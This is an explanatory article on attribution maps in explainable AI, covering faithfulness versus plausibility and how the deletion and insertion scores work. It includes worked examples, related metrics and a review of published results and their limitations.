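# Faithfulness and usefulness of attribution maps: the deletion metric and human understanding of models

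## What attribution maps, faithfulness and usefulness are

An attribution map gives each part of a model's input (a pixel, an image region, a word, a point in a time series) a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. The scores usually appear as a heatmap over the input. There are many methods for computing these maps, and they disagree with one another, so researchers need a way to rank them. A common choice is the deletion score, which measures how fast the model's output falls as parts of the input are removed, starting with the highest-scoring parts. Researchers take a fast fall as a sign that the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what drives the model's output.

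People make attribution maps to understand models, but the deletion score involves no people. It is an empirical question whether a map with a good deletion score also helps someone predict what the model will do. This question is hard to discuss without first separating several ideas that sound alike.

### A classifier that relies on snow

Given a photograph, an image classifier computes a number, the class score, for each class it can recognise, and outputs the class with the highest score. Some researchers work with the raw score and others with the probability that the network derives from all the raw scores. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the raw score because the probability of one class can rise just from the scores of other classes falling.

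Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give a much-used example in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. This pattern is hard to notice from the outputs alone. The classifier was right on eight of the ten test photographs they chose to show people, and its two mistakes were a wolf without snow behind it and a husky with snow.

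For the husky in the snow that the classifier labels a wolf, an accurate attribution map of the "wolf" score would have high values on the snow and values near zero on the dog. Ribeiro and colleagues computed their maps with LIME, a method that divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of patches and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, and each patch's weight in that model is its attribution.

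*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a general definition. For a model $F$ and an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, an attribution is a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the output $F(x)$ relative to a second input $x'$ that stands for absence. The second input is needed because giving credit to a cause always involves a comparison. For example, saying that the snow in an image is responsible for the output implies a claim about the output without the snow, and other pixels have to take the snow's place. These pixels are the replacement value, which many papers call the baseline. Common choices are black, blur and random noise.

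### How six methods compute a map

Six methods recur in this literature, and Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested all six on people in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Four of them start from the gradient of the class score, which is how much the score would change if a pixel changed very slightly.

Saliency, the method of Simonyan and colleagues, takes the size of that gradient at each pixel and ignores its sign. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value, by analogy with a linear model $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where $w_i x_i$ is exactly what feature $i$ adds to the total. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that a pixel whose value is zero therefore always gets an attribution of zero. If zero encodes black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

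Saliency and Gradient × Input both use the gradient at a single point, and a gradient can be zero at a point even though the feature matters. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a model that has one input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Its output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both methods assign nothing to the only input there is. Integrated Gradients, their own proposal, moves in a straight line from the replacement value to the actual input, averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

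$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the one-input model, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output. Attributions computed this way always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

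SmoothGrad adds random noise to each of several copies of an image and averages their gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues reasoned that because the gradient fluctuates between images that a person could not tell apart, a local average should be more meaningful than any single value. They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent generally worked well and that using more than 50 copies changed little.

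Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) also uses gradients, but at a late stage of the network. It takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which are small grids that record where in the image the network has detected some pattern. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the grids up and keeps only the positive values. The result is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in some of the networks used in the paper, and software then stretches it to the size of the photograph.

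Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the class score falls, so it needs no gradients. The method goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013).

Attribution methods can produce very different maps for the same photograph and classifier, and it is not always obvious that one of the maps is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give a small example. A model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, and the inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because that input limits the output. Another method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could change, gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

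### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate two properties of explanations. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity or correctness, is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. For the husky in the snow, a map that outlined the muzzle and ears would be plausible but unfaithful. A map that highlighted the snow would be faithful, but it would look odd to anyone who assumed that an animal classifier must rely on the animal.

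They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached that prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because nothing in it would give the judge reason to doubt it.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that asking people whether a map looks right cannot measure faithfulness. People who already knew how the model worked would not need the map. The same objection applies to tests that use human labels of the right answer. For example, a localization metric scores a map by how well it overlaps a region marked in advance, such as a box drawn around the object. On the husky photograph, the snow map would score low and the muzzle map would score high.

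Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare against, so they judged the maps by eye. After looking through 200 random images, they reported that SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, meaning that the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this is evidence of plausibility. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the scattered specks in a raw gradient map might accurately describe the network, since those pixels might be central to its decision.

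Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will differ from what the model does on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think it is unproductive to keep using counterexamples to prove that methods are not strictly faithful. They ask for measures of how faithful a method is, perhaps for a given model and task or a given neighbourhood of inputs, and of when that is enough for practical use. The deletion score at least has the right form for this, because it is a number that can show degrees of faithfulness.

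### What it means for a map to be useful

A map is useful to the extent that people who see it perform measurably better at a task than people who do the same task without explanations (the no-explanation condition). How useful a map is therefore depends heavily on the task chosen.

The first candidate is the ability to predict the model's output. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) describe a test called forward simulation, in which a person is given an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Colin and colleagues base their definition of understanding on this ability. They say someone understands a model's rules if they can apply them to new inputs and arrive at the model's output. Their example is the linear classifier, which people consider interpretable because they can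 reproduce it mentally.

A person may instead want to make a better decision with the model's help. The usual measure is human-AI team accuracy, which is how often the person's final answer is right after seeing the model's output, with or without an explanation. The correct decision can differ from the correct prediction of the model's output. The classifier labels the husky in the snow a wolf, so a person should answer "wolf" when predicting its output but "husky" when identifying the animal.

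Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical case in which attribution maps improve team accuracy without being faithful. A heatmap over a text marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the maps that mark content words more convincing, so they trust the model when it is right, and their decisions improve. But all the maps are unfaithful, because the marked words and punctuation had nothing to do with the model's output.

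A version of the same trick works on forward simulation. A reader who has worked out the true answer and noticed what the punctuation signals can infer that the model gave the other answer, without knowing anything about how it works. For this kind of reason, Colin and colleagues showed people explanations only while they were learning about the model, not during the test. Otherwise, a map that only revealed the model's output would earn a perfect score.

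Researchers measure people's feeling of understanding by asking them to rate how well they grasp the model. These ratings are easy to collect but a poor substitute for a test. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which people's perceived understanding often exceeded what they could demonstrate on objective tasks. They therefore used forward simulation as their main measure and kept the ratings as a separate, subjective one. Trust is also distinct from understanding, since a person can come to trust a system more without understanding it any better.

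### The assumption in two links

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of explanations into three categories, two of which involve people. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. In human-grounded evaluation, such as forward simulation with online volunteers, people who need not be experts do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Functionally-grounded evaluation, such as the deletion score, uses no people and relies on a formal definition as a proxy for the quality of the explanation.

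They added that a proxy is most appropriate once someone has validated it, for instance in experiments with people, and they listed which proxies suit which uses as an open problem. A later survey, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), defines the categories slightly differently. Functionally-grounded evaluation checks how well an explanation reflects the model, and human-grounded evaluation checks whether it is useful to people. Under these definitions, a deletion score could measure perfectly how well an explanation reflects the model without showing whether the explanation is useful.

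What would carry a researcher from the one to the other? Baer and colleagues observe that the promise of attribution maps depends on two links: the explanation must accurately reflect the model's reasoning, and that accuracy must translate into human understanding. For the deletion score, the assumption comes out like this:

1. A better deletion score means a more faithful map.
2. A more faithful map gives people a better understanding of the model.

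If a study finds no relation between deletion scores and people's predictions, the score may have failed to measure faithfulness, or faithfulness may have failed to help people make predictions. Either can happen without the other, and the comparison alone isn't enough to determine which did.

One reason for caution about the deletion score is that blacking out pixels creates an out-of-distribution input, meaning an image unlike those in the model's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that in tests of this type, the output might drop simply because the network was not trained on anything like the altered image.

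It seems safer, at first, to assume that faithful maps help people understand a model. Suppose two people are learning about the husky-or-wolf classifier, which relies on snow. One studies maps that mark the snow, and the other studies maps that mark the ears. Shown a new husky in a snowy field, the first person correctly predicts that the classifier will output "wolf", while the second looks at the ears and wrongly predicts "husky". Colin and colleagues make the same point more generally, writing that an explanation that oversimplifies the model may be easier to grasp but can mislead people if it is unfaithful.

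That argument is sound, but it compares a correct map with a completely wrong one, and researchers mostly use the deletion score to choose between methods that differ much less. Baer and colleagues suggest two reasons why smaller differences might not matter to people. The errors could fall in parts of the map that nobody attends to, or people could tolerate some error and still learn the right rule. Even an entirely faithful explanation can be useless. Colin and colleagues give the example of a complete list of a network's parameters, which no one could read.

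An attribution map shows where in the image a model's evidence lies, but not what the model detects there. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) examines the hypothesis that this is why attribution maps fall short. In the husky example, the location is enough, because anyone who sees that the background matters can infer that the model is detecting snow. But if a map highlighted the ears of two similar breeds, the reader would still not know whether the classifier relied on the ears being pointed or round.

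## How the deletion score works and why it is used to compare methods

If a classifier relies on the ears to tell two breeds of dog apart, whether on their shape, colour or something else, covering them should lower its score for the correct breed. The deletion score extends this test to a whole attribution map by removing parts of the input one after another, in order of their attributions. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the score in the form that most papers use, along with the insertion score, which runs the test in reverse.

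### The procedure

Computing the score takes an image, its attribution map and a model that returns class probabilities. Petsiuk and colleagues give these steps:

1. Run the model on the intact image and record the probability of the class it predicts.
2. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
3. Set the next *N* pixels in the ranking to zero.
4. Run the model on the altered image and record the probability of the same class as before.
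5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every pixel is zero.
6. Plot the recorded probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

Let $h_0$ be the probability for the intact image and $h_i$ the probability after the $i$-th of $n$ removals. With straight lines between the points of the curve, the trapezoid rule gives the area:

$$d = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h_{i-1} + h_i}{2}$$

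Both axes run from 0 to 1, so $d$ also lies between 0 and 1. A low value means the probability fell early, which counts as better. Researchers then average $d$ over many images, usually from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Papers differ in how many pixels they remove at each step. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *POLY-CAM*, removed 224 pixels at a time from images of 224 by 224 pixels, which takes 224 steps. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed 0.25 per cent of the pixels at a time for 100 steps and then 1 per cent at a time for 75 steps, so they sampled the start of the curve most densely. The colour that a pixel value of zero represents can also vary. Wagner and colleagues normalised the pixel values first, so zero in their experiments meant the average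 colour of the data, which is a grey, rather than black.

The formula for the area also varies, but this matters less. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the plain average of $h_1$ to $h_n$, which is lower than the trapezoid value by $(h_0 - h_n)/2n$. Since $h_0$ and $h_n$ are the same for every map of a given image, choosing between these two formulas cannot change which map scores best.

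### An example with four patches

Suppose an image consists of four patches, A to D, and the class score is

$$0.1 + 0.5A + 0.3B$$

where each letter is 1 while its patch is present and 0 after its removal. Patches C and D have no effect. In the photograph of the husky, A and B could be two patches of snow, and C and D two patches of dog. The table shows the class score after each removal for three different maps.

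| Removal order | Intact | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| B, A, C, D | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| C, D, B, A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.725 |

For the order A, B, C, D, the averages of neighbouring values are 0.65, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.1. They add up to 1.1, and dividing by the four steps gives a score of 0.275. The order B, A, C, D comes from a map that highlights both patches of snow but ranks them in the wrong order, which makes its score 0.05 worse. The order C, D, B, A comes from a map that highlights the dog, and its score is far worse.

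No order scores better than 0.275 here, so even a perfect map does not score zero. A random order scores 0.5 on average. The score therefore means little by itself, so researchers use it to compare maps of the same images and model. A less confident model would lower the curve, and so improve the deletion score, for every map.

### The insertion score

Insertion starts from an image with no usable content and restores pixels in the order of the ranking. The probability should rise quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues start from a heavily blurred copy of the image because sharp-edged pieces on a blank canvas can look like objects, and an oval piece might make the classifier output "balloon". For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant value because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

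If a missing patch has the same effect in both tests, inserting the example's patches in the order A, B, C, D gives class scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and an insertion score of 0.725. Each patch in this model contributes the same amount whatever else is present, so the deletion and insertion scores of any order add up to 1.0, the class score of the full image (0.9) plus that of the empty one (0.1). The insertion score therefore adds no information to the deletion score for this model.

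This changes when either of two patches is enough for a high class score. Suppose the class score is 0.9 as long as A or B is present, and 0.1 otherwise. A map that ranks the patches A, C, D, B misses half of the evidence by putting B last. Its insertion score is still 0.8, the best possible, because restoring A alone is enough. Its deletion score is also 0.8, the worst possible, because the class score stays at 0.9 until B is removed in the last step. A map that ranks them A, B, C, D has the same insertion score but a deletion score of 0.4, so the two maps differ only in their deletion scores.

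If the model instead needs both A and B, the two maps get the same deletion score, 0.2, but their insertion scores are 0.2 and 0.6. This is a good reason to report both scores. Englebert and colleagues subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, and several later papers rank methods by this difference.

*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) reports that deletion and insertion also ranked real methods differently when it compared maps for models that label every pixel of an image, and that insertion tended to favour broader maps. The paper therefore uses insertion as a complementary diagnostic and does not rank methods by it alone.

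Some papers also use the word "deletion" for a test that removes the *least* important pixels first. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), for instance, removes up to 90 per cent of the pixels, from the lowest attribution to the highest, and treats a higher area as better. As *READ* (2026) points out, removing the least important 30 per cent, for example, keeps the same regions as inserting the most important 70 per cent, so for a fixed ranking and replacement value this test adds nothing to insertion.

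Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, also define their deletion curve by removing the least relevant pixels first, and they plot the loss of output instead of the output. They derive from this that the insertion score equals one minus the deletion score. With the score in *RISE*, the two need not add up to one. In the example where either A or B is enough, the order A, B, C, D has an insertion score of 0.8 and a deletion score of 0.4, which add up to 1.2.

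### Why only the ranking matters

The procedure uses the attribution map only to rank the pixels, so any change to the values that preserves their order leaves the score unchanged. For example, multiplying the whole map by ten has no effect, and neither does squaring positive values. Schinagl and colleagues state that both deletion and insertion depend only on the relative order of the attributions.

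Here are three maps for the model $0.1 + 0.5A + 0.3B$, with values for A, B, C and D:

- 0.5, 0.3, 0, 0
- 0.97, 0.02, 0.01, 0
- 0.31, 0.30, 0.29, 0.28

All three maps have a deletion score of 0.275. The values in the first are the patches' true contributions. As a heatmap, the second would show a single bright patch, and a reader might conclude that B hardly matters. The third would look almost uniform and suggest that C, which has no effect on the model, contributes nearly as much as A. People look at colours, not ranks, so maps with identical deletion scores could give them very different ideas of the model.

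A small change in the values can also cause a large change in the score. Adding 0.03 to patch C in the first map changes neither the ranking nor the score. In the third map, the same addition moves C to the top of the ranking and raises the deletion score from 0.275 to 0.475. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes this problem in maps over text. The method it proposes came second on deletion with one language model and third with another, and did slightly worse on insertion. The paper's explanation is that its maps spread importance over many words, so a little noise can change how the words are ranked.

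Using a single ranking also means assuming that the best set of $n$ pixels is always contained in the best set of $n + 1$, a property of the model that Møller and colleagues call monotonicity. They show that if this holds, the ranking with the highest insertion score also gives the best set of pixels at every size.

Monotonicity can fail. Suppose patch A alone produces a class score of 0.5, while patches B and C produce 0.9 together but almost nothing separately. The best single patch is A, and the best pair is B and C, but no ranking can start with A and also have B and C as its top two. Møller and colleagues concede that monotonicity is arguably unrealistic for many real models, but note that anyone who shows a single graded heatmap implicitly assumes it.

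### Earlier and related measures

Altering pixels in the order of their attributions was done before *RISE*. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) tested their maps on a digit classifier with a procedure now known as pixel flipping. They reversed pixels, for example from black to white, and tracked the classifier's output.

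In one experiment, they took images of the digit 3 and computed maps for the class "8", in which pixels with negative values are evidence against an 8. When they flipped these pixels, starting with the most negative, the output for "3" fell sharply, and at some stages the classifier identified the image as an 8. The method worked less well for turning a 4 into a 9. It produced a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the output for "9" rose only moderately.

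A pixel in a black-and-white digit has an obvious opposite, but a pixel in a colour photograph does not. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, filled regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random values instead. Their reasoning was that a region is highly relevant if replacing its contents in arbitrary ways lowers the class score. They compared three attribution methods with a random order of regions, using 5,040 images from each of two collections of scenes. Their summary measure was the area *over* the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average fall in the class score:

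$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, and $L$ is the total number of replacements. A higher AOPC is better. For the three removal orders in the table above, the AOPC is 0.58, 0.54 and 0.22, so it ranks them in the same order as the deletion score.

μFidelity takes the size of the attributions into account as well as their order. Its first step is to draw many random subsets of pixels, all of the same size. For each subset $S$, one adds up the attributions $a_i$ of its pixels, removes those pixels from the image and records how far the class score falls. μFidelity is the correlation between the sums and the falls:

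$$\mu F = \operatorname{Corr}_{S} \left( \sum_{i \in S} a_i, \; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S}) \right)$$

where $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image without the pixels in $S$. The table applies it to the three maps from before, using all six pairs of patches and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation.

| Attributions of A, B, C, D | Deletion score | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.275 | 1.00 |
| 0.97, 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 0.275 | 0.82 |
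| 0.31, 0.30, 0.29, 0.28 | 0.275 | 0.95 |

μFidelity separates maps that the deletion score treats as equal, but it hardly penalises the nearly uniform one. Adding a constant to every attribution, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the correlation unchanged. A map can therefore look washed out and still score well.

Researchers who study text usually work with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, credit to DeYoung and colleagues. Both start from a rationale, meaning the top-ranked words. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the probability of the predicted class when the rationale disappears from the text. Sufficiency is about how well the rationale does alone. In the form that Zhao and Aletras use, where higher is better for both,

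$$C = \max(0, \; p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{text without rationale}))$$

$$S = 1 - \max(0, \; p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{rationale only}))$$

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.60 without the word "like" and 0.90 with only that word. The comprehensiveness of "like" as a rationale is then 0.35 and its sufficiency is 0.95. Zhao and Aletras also normalise both numbers by the model's output for an empty text, to compare different models and tasks more fairly. If that output is 0.50, the normalised comprehensiveness is 0.78 and the normalised sufficiency is 0.89.

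Comprehensiveness thus corresponds to one point on a deletion curve, and sufficiency to one point on an insertion curve. Zhao and Aletras compute both for rationales of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the text and combine the results, which gives a coarse version of each curve. For a rationale of fixed length, neither measure depends on how the map ranks the words inside it. If two maps both have "like" and "movie" as their top two words, their two-word rationales get the same values, even if the maps weight the words differently. Zhao and Aletras therefore propose a softer test that erases part of every word's internal representation, in proportion to its attribution.

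### Why researchers use it to rank methods

When *RISE* appeared, localization metrics were a common way to score attribution maps. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that these metrics penalise a correct map whenever the classifier relies on something outside the object, such as the road under a car. They argued that evaluating maps without people is fairer to the classifier, free of human bias, and cheaper.

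*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) shows how such a case can arise. The researchers trained an object detector, a model that draws labelled boxes around objects, on images with a coloured dot at one corner of every box around a fire hydrant or stop sign. The detector came to rely on the dots. When the researchers moved a dot well away from the hydrant, the detector could label empty background as a hydrant. A faithful map of that error has to highlight the dot, which is not part of any hydrant.

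These cases are convincing evidence against using localization to measure faithfulness. The deletion score avoids this mistake, because a map doesn't score higher just for matching what people expect, but the cases don't show that it is a good measure.

The score is also convenient because it requires no human annotation or participants and leaves the model unchanged, whereas some alternatives require training a new model on altered images. With the settings of Englebert and colleagues, scoring one method on 2,000 images takes about 450,000 runs of the model, or 224 per image. Producing a RISE map took far more runs per image, since they used 6,000 masked copies of each one.

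The score also works with almost any attribution method, because it needs only a ranking and the model's output. Researchers have adapted it fairly easily to other kinds of model. For object detectors, Petsiuk and colleagues replaced the class probability with a measure of how closely any box in the altered image matches the original detection in position, class and confidence. For video, *READ* ranks whole frames, patches within a frame, or patches across all frames.

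### The results in *RISE* and FGVis

*RISE* is also the name of an attribution method, which covers the image with thousands of random masks that each leave some regions visible and dim others to zero. It records the probability of the class for every masked image, and a pixel's attribution is the average probability over the masks that left it visible. Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with three other methods on the ImageNet validation images, using the image classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16.

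A year later, Wagner and colleagues used the deletion score to claim progress for their own method, FGVis. The table combines both sets of results.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (sliding window) | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
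| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| FGVis | 0.0644 | 0.0636 | not reported | not reported |

The four methods in the *RISE* paper rank in the same order in every column of the results table, with RISE first. Some of the gaps are small. On VGG16, RISE beat LIME by 0.0034 on deletion, while RISE's own score had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs. Insertion scores are better for ResNet50, but every deletion score is better for VGG16, although Petsiuk and colleagues remark that the values are better for ResNet50, the better classifier. Wagner and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 gives higher probabilities on average, which would raise its curves. The deletion score therefore does not show which of two models has the more faithful maps.

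RISE may have an advantage in this comparison because it builds its maps by dimming pixels to zero, and the deletion score measures the effect of setting pixels to zero. But RISE trailed an older method on one dataset in a localization test on ResNet50, scoring 88.9 per cent against 90.6 per cent. That test counts a hit when the highest point of a method's map falls inside a human-drawn box.

The 2020 paper on object detectors contains an even closer result. The new method, D-RISE, had a deletion score of 0.0440, compared with 0.0464 for a plain gradient map. Their insertion scores were much further apart, at 0.5622 and 0.4561, so reporting only deletion would have made the two methods look nearly equal.

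FGVis improved on RISE's deletion score by 40 per cent on ResNet50 and 35 per cent on VGG16. It searches each image for the smallest set of pixels whose removal makes the class probability drop sharply. Wagner and colleagues attributed the improvement to FGVis's ability to mark individual pixels along an edge, while other methods mark coarse regions that include unnecessary pixels.

Two things make the result harder to interpret. Wagner and colleagues took the other methods' scores from the *RISE* paper instead of rerunning those methods. More importantly, the search in FGVis optimizes for nearly the same thing that the deletion score measures, using the same replacement value, so a good score was to be expected.

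Searches of this kind can also exploit quirks of the network. Wagner and colleagues searched 1,000 images for parts that would make the classifier output the class it had given the lowest probability. An unrestricted search succeeded every time, although the images contained no object of that class. They therefore added a rule that an altered image must not activate any neuron that the original left inactive. With this rule, the success rate fell to 0.2 per cent on VGG16 and to zero on three other networks. FGVis used the rule when it set its record on the deletion score, so its maps probably don't just reflect such quirks.

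### From a measure to a training objective

Since then, Schinagl and colleagues have trained a neural network to produce attribution maps, with good deletion and insertion scores as the explicit objective. Because training needs an objective that changes smoothly and a ranking changes in jumps, they replace the strict ranking with a smooth approximation, in which a pixel can be partly in one position and partly in another.

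Møller and colleagues train a similar network, Ra-NEM. The training procedure picks a random number $k$, keeps only the $k$ highest-ranked pixels and adjusts the network so that these pixels alone preserve the classifier's output as well as possible. They scored nine methods on four image classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet images by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. Ra-NEM had the highest average, 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, 0.374 for Integrated Gradients and 0.294 for Saliency. Results varied a good deal between classifiers, and on VGG16 Ra-NEM came only fifth, 0.139 behind RISE.

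A method can also skip the map and search for the best ranking directly. The simplest such search is greedy. At each step, it tries every remaining region of the image and picks the one that helps most. In *PhaseWin* (2026), greedy search had the best scores overall, ahead of all the methods that compute a map first. On the classifier ResNet-101, it reached an insertion score of 0.7926. The paper's proposed method reached 0.7672 with about half as many runs of the model.

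When a method optimises the score directly, a high score shows that the optimisation worked. It shows that the map is faithful only if the score measures faithfulness, which needs separate evidence. Møller and colleagues did other checks. They confirmed, for example, that Ra-NEM's maps change almost completely when random numbers replace the classifier's weights, so the maps do not merely outline the object. They also measured how much of the image must be removed before the predicted class changes. On ResNet50 this was 17 per cent for Ra-NEM and 24 per cent for RISE, but this is another removal test and shares the deletion score's assumptions.

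### How widely researchers use the score, and how rarely they test people

Papers from 2026 still rank methods by these scores. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares its method with others by deletion and insertion on three image datasets and three classifiers. It also includes a test designed to prevent the shape of the removed area from revealing information, and it checks the maps against human-drawn boxes. Applied studies use the scores too. *Explainable artificial intelligence in deep learning–based detection of aortic elongation*, a study of chest X-rays, uses pixel flipping on 70 images to compare Grad-CAM with LIME. It sets single pixels to zero for Grad-CAM and whole segments for LIME, so the two methods were not tested in quite the same way.

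Englebert and colleagues use the scores but call them arguable. They consider visual assessment of the maps the gold standard and write that the scores should never replace it. This is nearly the opposite of the position in *RISE*, and it is open to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that a person who judges a map by eye is judging its plausibility.

Tests of whether an explanation helps people are rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 mentioned a human evaluation in the title or abstract, and 128 of those 253, or 0.7 per cent of all the papers, had carried one out.

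The true share is probably higher, since the search would miss any paper that didn't mention its study with participants in the title or abstract. Suh and colleagues point out that even if the figure were ten times higher, it would be only 7 per cent. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five evaluated with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. Both counts cover explainable AI in general, not just attribution maps.

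Existing human evaluations are often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Suh and colleagues found that many evaluations only asked participants whether the output seemed explainable, or which of two explanations was more explainable when one was clearly worse.

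## Computational tests of whether the deletion score measures faithfulness

Few papers test explanations on people, so most of the evidence about the deletion score comes from experiments on the score itself. A true test would compare the score with the correct attribution maps, but nobody has those for a large network, as Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) explain in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. Researchers have therefore looked for factors other than faithfulness that change the score. They have found several, and some can reverse the ranking of methods.

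### Damage to the image

Removing pixels can lower the class score because the model loses evidence it relied on, or because the altered image is so unlike the training data that the model no longer works properly on it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large the second effect can be.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested a ResNet50 that classified 76.68 per cent of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each photograph were replaced with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New networks of the same design, trained on photographs damaged in the same way, reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still held enough information to classify most of the photographs, but the original network couldn't use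 it because it hadn't been trained on such images.

Ninety per cent is an extreme amount to remove, and the early part of a deletion curve usually matters more. The deletion scores in *RISE* were around 0.1, so the class probability must have been low along most of the curve. But an early fall can also mislead. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) uses pixel flipping on two image classifiers to compare Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from Bach and colleagues that passes the output back through the network one layer at a time. Integrated Gradients produced by far the fastest initial fall, but its curve then levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network fail, and notes that the other two methods did not encounter them.

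If that is right, Integrated Gradients took its early lead by highlighting pixels whose alteration disrupts the network's classification, which need not be the pixels that produced the original classification. Someone who wants to know why the network classified the intact photograph as a dog would learn little from a map of those pixels, though one could argue that a faithful map should show this sensitivity because it is also a fact about the network.

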